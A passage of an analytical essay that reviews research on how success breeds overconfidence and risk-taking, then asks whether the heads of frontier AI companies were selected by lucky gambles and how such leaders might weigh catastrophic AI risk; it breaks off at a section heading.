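Simon Gervais and Terrance Odean (2001), in *Learning to Be Overconfident*, modelled a trader who must judge their own ability from their results and gives too much weight to successes. Suppose half of all traders are able and make good calls 60% of the time, while the rest make them 40% of the time. An unbiased trader uses Bayes' rule to estimate the chance that they are able. A biased trader counts failures correctly but treats each success as one and a half times as strong a sign of ability as it really is.

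| Record so far | Fair-minded trader's belief that they are able | Self-flattering trader's belief |
|---|---|---|
| 1 success | 60% | 69% |
| 1 success, 1 failure | 50% | 60% |
| 3 successes | 77% | 92% |
| 5 successes, 5 failures | 50% | 88% |

The fair-minded trader also grows more confident after a success, so rising confidence is not in itself a sign of bias. But getting five of ten calls right should leave a trader's opinion of their own ability unchanged, and the self-flattering trader ends up almost certain that they are skilled.

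People with a mild bias correct the error over a long career. In this example, an ordinary trader who overweights successes by less than about 22% will eventually learn their true ability, while one who overweights them by more will become ever surer of an ability they do not have. Gervais and Odean expect a mildly biased trader's overconfidence to peak early in their career and then decline. A founder whose whole record is one company may never get enough independent trials for their overconfidence to decline.

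Overconfidence costs these traders money because they trade too aggressively. Rich traders in the model still tend to be overconfident, because the successes that made them rich also raised their opinion of themselves.

Investors can also become overconfident by counting only some of their results. Gödker, Odean and Smeets (2025), in *Disposed to Be Overconfident*, argue that people judge their ability by their gains and losses on shares they have sold, rather than by how their whole portfolio has done. Many investors sell shares that have risen and keep those that have fallen, so the results they count are better than their overall results. Survey answers and trading records from Dutch retail investors fit this account. Since confidence might instead affect how people sell, the researchers also ran an experiment to establish that selling this way affects confidence. An executive who sells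 a thriving division and keeps funding a failing one could acquire a similarly flattering record.

### Playing with winnings

Richard Thaler and Eric Johnson (1990) proposed a mechanism in which the gambler knows the odds perfectly well but minds losing less. They called it the house money effect, after the casino's money that a winning gambler plays with. Take a lottery ticket that costs 40 cents and pays €1 half the time, so that the buyer gains 60 cents or loses 40. Someone who feels losses twice as strongly as gains values the ticket at

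0.5 × 0.60 − 0.5 × 2 × 0.40 = −0.10,

and refuses it. After a win at the same game, that person may think of a loss as merely a smaller win. Losses then no longer count double, the ticket is worth +0.10, and the person buys it.

Thaler and Johnson offered business students an even chance of winning or losing $9. Of those who had just won $30, 70% accepted, compared with 40% of those who had just lost $30. Li and Feldman repeated this problem and 16 others about how people keep mental accounts of money. *Mental accounting under the microscope* (Chambers, 2025) reports that they found support for 11 of the 17, mixed support for three and none for three. In their version of the $9 bet, 28% of 504 online participants gambled after an imaginary win and 17% after an imaginary loss. The difference was in the expected direction but much smaller. The replication had no comparison group without a prior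 win or loss, so part of the difference may come from losers becoming more careful.

Economists at Kiel University ran an experiment with 241 students. Each student had €8 and could buy up to ten 40-cent tickets in each of two rounds, and a coin toss decided who won. Students who received the €8 as a gift just before the game bought more tickets than those who had earned it by filling in questionnaires. Winning the first round had much less effect. In three of the four versions of the experiment, winners did not significantly change how many tickets they bought, and in the fourth they bought fewer.

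The winners were chosen by coin toss, so the experiment gives direct evidence of what winning causes, though only for small sums. The Kiel economists suspect that the house money effect requires many rounds or lopsided bets, which offer a small chance of a large gain and a large chance of a small loss. Founders often make such bets, so the effect could still matter for them.

Evidence from professional traders is mixed. Joshua Coval and Tyler Shumway (2005) found that traders at the Chicago Board of Trade took more risk in the afternoon after losing money in the morning. Yu-Jane Liu and colleagues (2010) found the reverse among market makers on Taiwan's futures exchange, who took above-average risks after a profitable morning.

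### Winners who become careful

Buser (2014) ran a laboratory contest in which participants competed in pairs, learned their score and whether they had won, and then chose a performance target for a second round. A higher target paid more, but anyone who missed their target earned nothing. Among people with the same first-round score, chance determined who won, because it depended on their opponent. Losers chose higher targets than winners with the same score. They then performed worse, failed more often and earned less.

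Buser measured willingness to attempt something difficult, which is slightly different from willingness to gamble at known odds. But the experiment shows that winning can make people less ambitious than losing does, and that the losers can be the ones who overreach.

Success may also encourage people to repeat what worked. *Microfoundations of Exploitation and Exploration Behavior* cites a 2014 experiment by Billinger and colleagues, in which people who had searched successfully stayed close to what had worked, while those who failed gradually explored more widely. Whether this habit leads a leader to take less risk depends on what worked. A chief executive who got rich by borrowing heavily and buying rivals may explore less but keep taking the same risks.

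### Learning from danger

People who come through a dangerous event unharmed may conclude that such events are less dangerous than they had thought. Bernile, Bhagwat and Rau (2017), in *What doesn't kill you will only make you more risk-loving*, studied whether childhood disasters had this effect on American chief executives. Those who had experienced fatal disasters without extremely bad consequences ran their companies more aggressively, while those who had witnessed the worst disasters were more conservative. The pattern appeared in the companies' borrowing, cash holdings and how often they bought other companies. The University of Oregon's *Building the Risk-Loving CEO* describes the mild events as those that killed no more than one person and did less than $10,000 of damage.

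A study that only compared executives who had and had not lived through a disaster could have missed this, because the two effects would partly cancel out. The finding may also apply to careers built on successful gambles. People still at the top have mostly had the mild kind of experience with financial risk, in which they faced real danger but escaped the worst. People who were ruined learned a harsher lesson and are less likely to hold power.

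Extending this finding from childhood floods to business gambles is speculative, because a child doesn't choose a disaster and can't take credit for surviving it. The evidence for the childhood effect is also observational and has the same limits as the study of polluted birthplaces. Living through a mild disaster might have affected who became a chief executive as well as how they behaved in the job. Bernile and colleagues nevertheless advise boards to consider candidates' early experiences when judging whether their attitudes suit the company.

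### What chief executives do after a success

Acquisitions are useful for studying this question because they are large, public and often under the chief executive's personal control. Mathew Hayward and Donald Hambrick (1997) examined the premium in 106 large acquisitions, which is the amount the buyer paid above the target's market price. Premiums were higher when the buyer's own shares had recently done well, when the press had praised its chief executive, and when the chief executive earned much more than the next-best-paid officer. These relationships were stronger where the board was weak. The buyers' shareholders lost money on average, and lost more when the premium was higher.

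Hayward and Hambrick interpret this as hubris, but they could not observe what the executives believed. A company that has done well may have good reason to pay more if it can run the target better than anyone else. The shareholders' losses make this explanation less likely to hold in general.

Billett and Qian (2008), in *Are Overconfident CEOs Born or Made?*, followed chief executives from one acquisition to the next. Investors' reaction to a chief executive's first deal was neutral on average, but the buyer's share price tended to fall when the same person announced later ones. Chief executives whose earlier deals had gone well were more likely to buy again, but the share price still tended to fall when they did. They also bought more of their own company's shares before later deals than before the first, which suggests that they sincerely expected the deals to succeed. Newswise's *Researchers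 Link Questionable Mergers to CEO Arrogance* summarises the study as finding that overconfident chief executives are made rather than born. The neutral reaction to first deals fits this conclusion, because someone born overconfident would presumably have overpaid the first time too.

Selection can produce the same pattern, however. Suppose each acquisition by a group of overconfident executives lowers the share price by 1% on average, with a standard deviation of 3%, and only those whose first deal did better than average buy again. The first deals of these repeat buyers will have raised the share price by about 1.4% on average. Their second deals will lower it by 1% on average, even though the executives are no more overconfident than before. This objection applies only to comparisons among repeat buyers, because the average over all first deals would also be −1%. Later deals might also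 do worse because a company buys the best available target first.

In *Acquisitions, Overconfident Managers and Self-attribution Bias*, Petmezas and Doukas also tested whether overconfidence comes from earlier success, and found evidence that it does. But one of their two measures of overconfidence was having made many acquisitions, which partly assumes the conclusion. Their other measure, executives' trading in their own company's shares, is more independent.

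Ulrike Malmendier and Geoffrey Tate's *Superstar CEOs* (2009) dealt with regression to the mean more directly. It compared chief executives who won prestigious awards from business magazines between 1975 and 2002 with executives who had similar records and companies but did not win. In the three years after an award, the winners' shares did roughly 15% to 26% worse than the comparison group's. If the awards had simply marked the end of a lucky run, both groups should have declined by about the same amount.

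The award winners' pay rose, and they spent more time writing books and sitting on other companies' boards. Their companies also became more likely to manipulate reported earnings. These changes were all largest where governance was weak. This is fairly good evidence that fame changes how executives behave, though the judges may have noticed something about the winners that the matching missed. It is weaker evidence that fame makes executives take larger risks, because a distracted or greedy executive can do badly without taking them.

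### Copying the winner

One person's lucky success can also lead other people to take larger risks. In *Leading with the (recently) successful?*, Ehret, Vogt and colleagues (2021) had laboratory participants make investment choices in teams, where they could see which teammates had done best. The top performers had taken large risks and been lucky (University of Lausanne, *Success Visibility and the Evolution of Risk-Taking Cultures*). The researchers designed the task so that copying successful people could not systematically improve anyone's decisions, but many participants copied them anyway. The average risk in the teams rose substantially and stayed higher.

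*When imitating successful others fails* reports experiments in which people could choose whose decisions to look at before making their own. In the first, which had 96 participants, people imitated successful others who had won by luck with a risky option that was plainly worse than the safe one.

Since the experimenters controlled what participants could see, these studies are good evidence that visible winners can cause others to take more risk. The effect depends on what else participants can see. In another laboratory market, letting traders see one another's portfolios reduced their exposure to risk by 36%. Exposure was lowest when the experimenters highlighted the lowest earner. When they highlighted the top earner, traders took about as much risk as they did with no information about others.

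A company that celebrates its best performers and says little about employees who tried the same thing and failed is more like the teams than the market with open portfolios. If promising managers copy the bets that made their leader famous, the company could take more risk even if the leader's own appetite for risk stays the same.

### When overconfidence pays

Overconfidence benefits some companies. Alberto Galasso and Timothy Simcoe (2011) studied large American companies between 1980 and 1994 and found that those with overconfident chief executives produced more patents, weighted by how often later patents cited them. The link held when they compared the same company under different chief executives, and it was stronger in competitive industries. David Hirshleifer, Angie Low and Siew Hong Teoh (2012) found that overconfident chief executives spent more on research and got more patents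 and citations for each dollar spent. Their companies' share prices were more volatile, and the better results appeared only in innovative industries.

Much of this work infers overconfidence from when executives cash in their share options. A chief executive already has a great deal of wealth tied to the company and would normally cash in profitable options early to spread the risk. One who holds them until the last year before they expire, known as a "Longholder", appears to expect the share price to keep rising. But an executive might also hold options because a valuable invention really is on the way, in which case the coming patents would explain the apparent overconfidence.

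*What Is CEO Overconfidence?* (Kaplan, Sorensen and Zakolyukina, 2020) checked the measure against detailed assessments of executives. Longholders had many traits that psychologists associate with overconfidence, and they scored lower on general ability. This supports the usual interpretation that longholders are overconfident and makes it less likely that most were simply well informed. It does not show that overconfidence causes innovation, because a board that already plans to pursue an ambitious invention may look for a chief executive who believes in it.

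*When Overconfident CEOs Deliver Higher Returns* (2026) argues that overconfident CEOs can earn more for shareholders during acquisition waves, when many companies in an industry are buying others at once. A cautious buyer who waits for proof that a deal makes sense may find that competitors have already taken the best targets.

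## Have frontier AI leaders been selected by gambles that paid off?

Writers who suspect that the heads of AI companies rose through lucky gambles have mostly relied on anecdotes and psychology rather than systematic studies. A proper study would have to follow everyone who tried to build advanced AI, including those nobody remembers, and record the odds they faced at the time. Examining the public careers of seven leaders is a much weaker test. It can show whether the hypothesis fits these people, but not how many others took the same risks and lost.

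### Who makes the argument

The management professor Michael Watkins made a version of this argument in IMD's *Decisions about the future of AI shouldn’t be made by “dark personalities”* (2023), days after OpenAI's board dismissed and then reinstated Sam Altman. He argues that overconfidence and narcissism help technology founders attract investors and staff, and that people with these traits should not make decisions about AI. If he is right, founders are selected for boldness, whether or not their gambles have paid off. His evidence about Altman is weak. It includes a remark to *The New Yorker* about keeping guns, gold and gas masks in case of disaster, which sounds more like caution than a taste for risk.

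If Anyone Builds It suggests that an executive in 2015 could probably raise tens of millions of dollars by calling AI a danger to the world, as long as they did not seem too upset about it. People who said that building AI would be unacceptable got puzzled looks instead. The writers had spoken to many of the founders beforehand, but they admit that part of their account is a guess.

The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen takes the opposite view of Elon Musk's career. He said in an interview reported by Fortune (2023) that Tesla and SpaceX should both have gone under several times, and probably would have with any other founder. Helen Toner, who sat on the board that dismissed Altman, points to competition instead. She told Pillay, in *The ‘Oppenheimer Moment’ That Looms Over Today’s AI Leaders*, that AI teams have had to skip steps to launch before a rival. If competition explains most of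 what these companies do, replacing their leaders with more cautious people would change less than Watkins hopes.

### Seven careers

The table shows one large bet from each leader's career and what followed.

| Leader | Large bet | Odds stated | Result | Who then gave money or authority | Notable failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sam Altman, OpenAI | Left university to found Loopt, a location-sharing app, in 2005 | None widely reported | Another company bought it for about $43 million in 2012 | Paul Graham, who chose him to run Y Combinator; later Microsoft | Loopt attracted few users |
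| Dario Amodei, Anthropic | Left OpenAI to co-found Anthropic in 2021 | None widely reported | Investors valued it at about $1.5 trillion in November 2026 | Jaan Tallinn and Sam Bankman-Fried; later Google and Amazon | None widely reported |
| Demis Hassabis, Google DeepMind | Co-founded DeepMind in 2010 to build general AI | None widely reported | Google bought it in 2014 | Google, which put him in charge of its merged AI labs in 2023 | His video game company closed in 2005 |
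| Elon Musk, xAI | Put his PayPal fortune into SpaceX and Tesla | Expected Tesla to fail, by his later account | Both narrowly survived 2008 | NASA and private investors | Lost his job as head of PayPal's predecessor in 2000 |
| Mark Zuckerberg, Meta | Refused $1 billion for Facebook in 2006 | None widely reported | Investors valued it at $104 billion in 2012 | Shareholders who accepted his control of the votes | Virtual reality has cost Meta more than $60 billion |
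| Sundar Pichai, Google | Pushed for Google to build a browser, Chrome | None widely reported | Chrome became the most popular browser | Google's founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin | None widely reported |
| Liang Wenfeng, DeepSeek | Ran a computer-driven hedge fund and bought AI chips in bulk | None widely reported | The fund's profits paid for DeepSeek | Outside investors, from 2026 | The fund had heavy losses in 2021 |

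Two of the seven stepped back from daily management in 2026. *Alphabet AI Shakeup* (2026) reports that Hassabis became chair of Google DeepMind and chief scientist of its parent company in August, while Koray Kavukcuoglu took over running the lab. Altman was still OpenAI's chief executive on 1 December, according to The Free Press Journal's *ChatGPT Turns 4*. But Parekh's *AI* (2026) relays a report by The Verge that the company's president, Greg Brockman, now runs its daily operations.

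After Musk, Liang fits the hypothesis best. He began trading with two classmates during the 2008 financial crisis, and DeepSeek grew out of the hedge fund they founded, according to The Straits Times' *DeepSeek founder worth US$55 billion after latest fundraising*. The fund bought a large stock of advanced chips before the United States tightened its limits on selling them to China, according to Mint's *DeepSeek’s Liang Wenfeng becomes world’s richest AI founder*. Unless Liang foresaw those limits, he was partly lucky to own chips his Chinese rivals could no longer buy. But he could pay for DeepSeek without outside investors, so he didn't need anyone to mistake his luck for skill.

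Altman and Hassabis both gained authority after disappointing results. Altman's start-up, Loopt, had raised more than $30 million, so its sale made little for its investors. Paul Graham, a founder of the start-up investor Y Combinator, had praised Altman's determination for years, and he made Altman its president two years after the sale. Hassabis took a doctorate in neuroscience after his games company closed, and DeepMind's early investors backed him although he had no earlier business success. In both cases investors were judging the man more than his results, though they could still have been attracted to boldness.

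Altman seems to have a large appetite for financial risk. In 2023 he told *MIT Technology Review* that he had put all his liquid wealth into two companies, one working on nuclear fusion and the other on extending human life. But he already ran OpenAI when he made those investments, so they can't explain how he got the job.

Amodei had no fortune from an earlier gamble when he left OpenAI. WGCU's *Investors scramble for a piece of AI giant Anthropic in blockbuster IPO* (2026) says that he and his colleagues quickly raised hundreds of millions of dollars. About $500 million came from Bankman-Fried's companies in 2022. Bankman-Fried, who had grown rich partly through luck, was therefore choosing which AI company to fund, and his choice did well enough to help repay FTX's customers. The selection argument usually concerns the leader's luck, but the luck of the leader's funders can matter too.

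Zuckerberg's refusal to sell Facebook looks like excellent judgement because Facebook went on to succeed. The discount website Groupon turned down about $6 billion from Google in 2010, and ten years later its shares were worth a small fraction of that. Zuckerberg may have understood his company better than Groupon's founders understood theirs, but the two refusals alone don't show that he did.

### Musk in 2008

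Musk received about $176 million when eBay bought PayPal in 2002, and he put most of it into SpaceX and Tesla. By August 2008, three SpaceX rockets had failed to reach orbit. A journalist told PBS that they had cost Musk about $100 million of his own money. Meanwhile, Tesla was trying to raise money for an electric car during a financial crisis. Fox Business' *Elon Musk reveals 'nightmare year'* reports that Musk had about $40 million left and divided it between the two companies.

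Musk told his biographer Ashlee Vance that giving everything to one company would have improved its chances but killed the other, while dividing the money might have killed both. Suppose one company had a 60% chance of survival with all the money, or each had a 40% chance with half. Dividing the money saves more companies on average, 0.8 compared with 0.6. But if the recession meant that both would survive or both would fail, dividing it also raises the chance of losing everything from 40% to 60%. Under these assumptions, Musk's decision to divide the money had a higher expected value and a higher risk of ruin.

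The fourth rocket reached orbit on 28 September. SpaceX had no money for another launch, Musk says in a talk transcribed by STVP (2024), Stanford University's entrepreneurship programme. A fourth failure would have been "absolutely game over", he says in *Why SpaceX's Elon Musk Says 2008 Was His 'Worst Year' Ever*. On 23 December NASA awarded SpaceX a $1.6 billion contract to carry cargo to the International Space Station. Tesla closed its financing at 6pm on Christmas Eve. Without it, Musk said in an exchange quoted by Pressman (2021), the company's wage payments would have bounced two days later.

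In an interview covered by Greentech Media in 2014, Musk said he had thought Tesla would most likely fail. He said this after Tesla had succeeded, and a successful founder may remember the odds as worse than they were. Still, his remark suggests a large appetite for risk more than overoptimism.

Andreessen's view and the luck hypothesis can both be right about that year. Suppose an ordinary founder had a 30% chance of clearing each of three hurdles: the launch, the NASA contract and the Tesla financing. He would have a 2.7% chance of clearing all three. If Musk's ability raised his chances to 60%, 60% and 50%, he would have an 18% chance of clearing them all. He would be nearly seven times as likely as the ordinary founder to keep both companies, but would still have an 82% chance of losing at least one. These percentages are invented, but any plausible set would give a similar answer, because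 even an able person is likely to fail at least one of several uncertain steps.

Independent evidence points to SpaceX's engineering skill. The third rocket failed because leftover thrust pushed its first stage into the second after they separated. Engineers lengthened the delay before separation, and the fourth rocket flew eight weeks later. The fourth launch therefore had better odds than a record of three failures suggests. SpaceX's next rocket, the Falcon 9, has since flown hundreds of times with very few failures, a far more thorough test of the company's ability than a single launch in 2008.

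NASA's decision to give SpaceX a contract also looks more reasonable than a coach's decision to reward a lucky goal. When SpaceX reached orbit, the agency learned something new about the company. NASA gave a similar contract on the same day to Orbital Sciences, an established company, so it was not simply rewarding the winner of a gamble.

Tesla's funding round is a better example of people rewarding boldness. When nobody else would invest, Musk offered to put up all the money himself. According to his interviewer in the STVP transcript, this turned the other investors' fear into greed, and they joined in. They changed their minds because of how much Musk was willing to risk, before anyone knew whether Tesla would survive.

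Musk's earlier success also helped to pay for his mistakes. In 2006 NASA chose SpaceX and Rocketplane Kistler to develop cargo spacecraft. Rocketplane Kistler could not raise enough private money, so NASA ended its funding the following year, and the company filed for bankruptcy in 2010. SpaceX might also have gone bankrupt without Musk's PayPal fortune.

Musk's position in AI today depends on those few months in 2008. He founded xAI in 2023, and it later became part of SpaceX, which raised $75 billion when it went public in June 2026. He fits the first half of the hypothesis well, since he took an enormous risk that could easily have ruined him and gained power because it succeeded. His case gives less support to the claim that observers mistook luck for skill, because he can use the money SpaceX raised whether or not anyone believes he is a genius.

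### Pichai's promotion

Pichai joined Google in 2004 as a product manager. According to El Cronista's *Sundar Pichai, India-born Google CEO*, his early projects included the Google Toolbar and Chrome, and he became chief executive in 2015, when Page and Brin created the parent company Alphabet. He took over Alphabet as well in 2019. He never had to stake his savings on a company, and if Chrome had failed, he would have missed a promotion at most.

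Chrome was still a bet, and Eric Schmidt, Google's chief executive at the time, had opposed building a browser for years. Google could also advertise Chrome on the most visited page on the internet, so we can infer less about Pichai from its success than we could about the founder of an independent browser company that did as well. In the promotion contests described earlier, managers with riskier projects win too often, and a board would see only that the project had worked. Pichai could therefore have benefited from luck without being a gambler.

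Sundar Pichai's career offers little sign of an unusual taste for risk. Google bought DeepMind before he became chief executive, so he inherited much of the company's position in AI. After OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, critics called him too cautious because Google had been testing a similar chatbot without opening it to the public. His career shows that someone can come to lead a frontier AI company by rising through a firm that was already rich. Successful gamblers are therefore not the only people who reach the top, but one exception can't show that they have no advantage.

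### Was the bet on scaling lucky?

The companies these people run share a bet on scaling, the idea that larger models trained on more data with more computing power would keep getting better. Jared Kaplan, Sam McCandlish and colleagues at OpenAI published the best-known evidence for it in January 2020, in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*. Amodei was one of them. They trained many language models of different sizes and measured each one's loss, a number that shows how badly a model predicts the next piece of a text. When neither the size of the model nor the amount of data was a bottleneck, they found that

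loss ∝ C^(−0.05),

where C is the computing power used in training. Ten times as much computing power multiplies the loss by 0.89, a fall of 11%. Halving the loss takes about a million times as much, since 2 to the power of 20 is roughly a million. This is a steady improvement at a rapidly rising price, so the bet makes financial sense only if small falls in loss make a model much more useful.

Whether the bet was luck depends on when each person made it. Altman, Musk and others founded OpenAI in 2015, and Microsoft invested $1 billion in July 2019, before the paper appeared. They had weaker evidence, though researchers at the Chinese company Baidu had published similar curves in 2017. Amodei and his co-founders started Anthropic in 2021, after they had measured the trend themselves and seen it continue, so their decision looks much more like an informed forecast.

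The forecast also held for later models. The trend continued with OpenAI's GPT-3, described in May 2020, over another hundredfold increase in computing power with only small deviations. For GPT-4, OpenAI accurately predicted the final loss from models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of the computing power. A lucky guess would be unlikely to stay so accurate over such a range.

One of the paper's recommendations was wrong. Kaplan and colleagues advised developers with ten times the computing power to make a model about five times larger but train it on less than twice as much data. Researchers at DeepMind found in 2022 that model size and data should grow by about the same factor, a little over three. Their 70-billion-parameter model outperformed an older model four times its size trained with the same amount of computing power. Companies that had followed the earlier advice had spent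 money inefficiently, but the paper's central claim still held.

The paper did not predict that people would pay for the results. OpenAI staff released ChatGPT as a research preview and were surprised by how fast it spread. Anthropic had its own chatbot in 2022 but held it back. If Anthropic had released first, it might have become the household name. The technical bet had good evidence behind it, but much of the commercial outcome was uncertain even to the people who knew the technology best.

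DeepSeek seemed at first to undermine the need for so much spending. In early 2025 it said that training its main model had cost less than $6 million. Nairametrics' *DeepSeek’s Lian Wenfeng’s networth hits $36billion, becomes world’s richest AI startup founder* (2026) recounts that Hassabis called the figure exaggerated and misleading because it probably covered only the last stage of training. DeepSeek's technical report had excluded earlier research and experiments from the total. Since late 2024, many of the gains have also come from training models to work through problems in steps and letting them use more computing power on each answer, so someone who had bet only on making models larger would have been partly wrong.

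Because these leaders made the same bet, their success is weaker evidence of skill. If seven people made independent bets that each had a 30% chance of paying off, the chance of all seven winning would be about 1 in 4,600, and their joint success would be strong evidence of skill. But if all seven bet on scaling, and scaling had a 30% chance of working, the chance of all seven winning would be 30%.

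Even if the evidence for scaling was good, AI leaders may still have been selected for their appetite for risk. Google had more money and chips than OpenAI in 2020, and its researchers had invented the transformer, the design behind these language models. Many organisations could read the same papers, but few were willing to spend so much on scaling. Those few may have understood the evidence better or worried less about losing the money.

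### The founders who lost

Several founders made similar bets but did not end up running a frontier company, and others tried different methods. These are some of the better-known cases.

| Founder and company | Bet | What happened | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mustafa Suleyman, Inflection AI (2022) | Very large models for a personal assistant | Microsoft hired him and most of his staff in 2024 | Became head of Microsoft AI |
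| Noam Shazeer, Character.AI (2021) | Large models for conversation | Google hired him and licensed the technology in 2024 for a reported $2.7 billion | Became a leader of Google's Gemini project |
| David Luan, Adept (2022) | Large models that operate other software | Amazon hired him and much of his team in 2024 | Led an AI lab at Amazon |
| Dileep George and Scott Phoenix, Vicarious (2010) | Brain-inspired models that learn from little data | An Alphabet company bought it in 2022 for about $100 million | George joined DeepMind |
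| Douglas Lenat, Cyc (1984) | Millions of facts and rules written by hand | It found some commercial uses but never became a general AI | Lenat led it until he died in 2023 |

It is hard to explain the winners by better judgement alone, because Suleyman, Shazeer and Luan also had strong records and believed in scaling. Suleyman had co-founded DeepMind, Shazeer had helped to invent the transformer, and Luan had been a vice-president at OpenAI. Suleyman's company, Inflection, raised $1.3 billion in 2023 and still could not compete for long. The difference was not pure chance, since these founders started after OpenAI, and Anthropic's founders were unusually experienced in training large models. But someone comparing their records with Amodei's in 2022 would have had trouble predicting that he would do better.

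Vicarious and Cyc show that the choice of method also mattered. Musk and Zuckerberg both invested in Vicarious, which sold for less than half of what it had raised. They were rich enough to back several approaches, so they could easily afford for one to fail, as Sequoia could with FTX. George and Phoenix had far more to lose if their approach was wrong.

The table has its own survivorship bias. It lists founders who raised large sums or lasted for decades, and leaves out the many whose companies closed before anyone wrote about them.

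The founders whom larger companies hired also lost much less than Musk would have lost in 2008. The simple gamble at the start became attractive once someone refunded half of every lost stake, and big technology companies have in effect offered well-known AI researchers a refund. Someone with an ordinary appetite for risk might therefore start an AI company, so Amodei's decision to found Anthropic is weaker evidence of a gambler's temperament than Musk's decision to put his last money into two failing companies.

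### Their other forecasts

A long list of forecasts written down in advance would help separate insight from luck. These leaders have made many forecasts, but most are too vague or too far in the future to check. The table lists some with dates.

| Forecast | What happened |
|---|---|
| Musk, 2018: without a dramatic change in its execution and resources, OpenAI has no chance of mattering next to Google | OpenAI got $1 billion from Microsoft seven months later, so the condition may have failed |
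| Musk, 2019: more than a million Tesla robotaxis on the road in 2020 | There were none in 2020; Tesla began a small service in 2025 |
| Musk, March 2024: AI will probably be smarter than any single person in 2025 | By February 2025 he expected it in the next few years |
| Altman, January 2025: agents may join the workforce in 2025 and materially change companies' output | Programmers adopted agents widely; their effect on companies' total output is hard to measure |
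| Zuckerberg, January 2025: during 2025 Meta's assistant will reach a billion people and its Llama 4 model will lead the field | The assistant reached a billion monthly users by May; Llama 4 did not lead |
| Hassabis, January 2025: he hopes for AI-designed drugs from his company Isomorphic Labs in clinical trials by the end of the year | The company missed the date |
| Amodei, March 2025: AI will write 90% of code within three to six months | He later said this was true at Anthropic; Google put its share of new code at 75% in April 2026 |

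Every forecast that clearly missed was too optimistic about what AI or the leader's own company would do by the stated date. Amodei's forecast came close. Google's figure comes from Hindustan Times' *Sundar Pichai says AI now influences almost all code at Google*. Pichai adds there that the percentage no longer means much because AI affects all of the company's code. He was more cautious about self-improving AI, and said in October 2026 that Google was still far from the end of that process. Liang has made few public forecasts. In a 2024 interview he said general AI might take two, five or ten years, a range too wide to test his judgement soon.

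Famous forecasts are a skewed sample, because journalists repeat the boldest ones. Some were also sales pitches, and a chief executive may announce an ambitious date more to motivate staff than to give an honest estimate. The pattern is therefore weak evidence that these leaders are overoptimistic in private. It does show that being right about scaling did not make them reliable about dates, much as the economists who correctly predicted extreme events were poor at predicting ordinary ones.

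Musk's 2018 forecast came up again when he sued OpenAI and lost in May 2026. OpenAI's lawyer William Savitt told reporters that Musk had a long history of "very bad predictions" about the company, according to The Free Press Journal's *'The Judge & Jury Never Actually Ruled On The Merits'*. Savitt was Musk's opponent in the case, and his description leaves out the condition Musk had attached to the forecast. Musk had also agreed in 2018 that OpenAI probably needed large investors, according to evidence described in SFist's *Federal Jury and Judge Side With OpenAI* (2026). OpenAI found those investors after Musk had left its board, so he did not share the credit.

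### Who can remove a successful founder?

On 17 November 2023 OpenAI's board dismissed Altman, saying he had not been consistently candid with it. The board controlled a non-profit, and Watkins notes that its members had no financial stake in the company's success. On paper, few boards were better placed to dismiss the founder of a highly successful company.

Altman was back within five days. More than 700 of about 770 employees had threatened to leave for Microsoft, which had offered them jobs. Most of the directors who had dismissed him left the board. A law firm hired by the new board concluded in March 2024 that his conduct had not required his removal.

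The employees may have believed that Altman was an exceptional leader, but they also had money at risk. OpenAI was arranging a sale of employees' shares at a valuation of about $86 billion, and his departure put the sale in doubt. An employee who thought Altman's success was mostly luck would have had the same financial reason to sign. The board also weakened its case by explaining very little in public. It might have kept more support if it had given detailed reasons.

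Altman owned no direct stake in OpenAI at the time. He could return because investors and employees thought their own wealth depended on him. This route from success to power differs from outcome bias, because people who had profited from his results protected him whatever they thought those results showed about his judgement.

Musk's lawsuit was another attempt to remove Altman. During the trial, lawyers confronted Altman with statements by former colleagues, including Mira Murati, OpenAI's former chief technology officer. According to Engadget's *The jury in the OpenAI case has ruled against Elon Musk*, Murati had said he told one person one thing and another the opposite. The jury decided only that Musk had sued too late, so the verdict didn't settle whether Altman was honest.

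Other founders are protected by their votes. Zuckerberg controls a majority of the votes at Meta, and Musk about 82% at SpaceX. Liang still owned 67.4% of DeepSeek after it raised more money in late 2026. Amodei has much less formal protection, since he and his six co-founders together own about 10% of Anthropic, according to Khaleej Times' *Anthropic valued at over $2 trillion in Nasdaq debut* (2026). Pichai, who gambled least to get his job, may be the easiest to dismiss, because Page and Brin hold most of the votes at Alphabet.

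## What does a record of successful gambles show about handling catastrophic risk?

A founder who gambles with investors' money can leave them with the loss, but if AI caused human extinction, the heads of the AI companies would die too. Even a habitual gambler has a strong reason to avoid a bet that could kill him, so it may not matter how these leaders reached the top.

### Why a leader who wants to live might proceed

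Suppose a leader is deciding whether to build a powerful new AI system. Let p be the chance of catastrophe as the leader sees it, B the gain if all goes well, and L the loss in a catastrophe. Proceeding has a positive expected value when

(1 − p)B > pL,

which means that p must be below B / (B + L). A leader who considers a catastrophe twenty times as bad as success is good will therefore accept a risk of up to 1 in 21, or about 4.8%.

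If the true risk is 10%, a leader who knew this would stop, because proceeding has an expected value of 0.9B − 2B, or −1.1B. A leader who put the risk at 2.5% would expect to gain 0.475B and go ahead, despite wanting to live just as much. The table adds two leaders who proceed for a different reason.

| Leader | Believed risk | Loss compared with gain | Highest acceptable risk | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
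| Careful and well informed | 10% | 20 times | 4.8% | Stops |
| Overoptimistic | 2.5% | 20 times | 4.8% | Proceeds |
| Large risk appetite | 10% | 8 times | 11.1% | Proceeds |
| Bankman-Fried, offered a second Earth | 49% | Equal | 50% | Proceeds |

Overoptimism lowers a leader's estimate of p, the probability of catastrophe, while a large risk appetite lowers the weight he gives to L, the loss, compared with B, the benefit. Outsiders can't easily tell the two apart, but they call for different responses. Good evidence that the risk is 10% would stop an overoptimistic leader but not one with a large risk appetite, who already believes it. A purely selfish leader may also have a low L, because he counts only his own death where a government would count eight billion.

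The danger can be high even if most potential founders judge the risk well. Suppose 20 people could each start the project, and each has an independent 10% chance of wrongly putting the risk below 4.8%. The chance that at least one of them goes ahead is then 88%. The philosophers Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg call this the unilateralist's curse. The curse fits the view in If Anyone Builds It that the founders of AI companies were the people who had talked themselves out of believing in the danger.

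Competition can also push a leader to proceed even when he is neither overoptimistic nor fond of risk. Suppose rivals will build the system anyway, with a 10% risk of catastrophe, and he would gain half as much from a rival's success as from his own. If his loss from a catastrophe would be twenty times his gain from his own success, he does better by joining the race, even if that raises the risk to 12%. He expects a net loss either way, because a catastrophe caused by a rival would harm him too.

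Elon Musk gave a reason of this kind in June 2025, when he said he had dragged his feet on AI until he realised it was happening whether or not he took part. *If Anyone Builds It* accepts such reasoning as one factor, but gives more weight to wishful thinking and to a culture in which researchers have become used to enormous risks.

### How little survival proves

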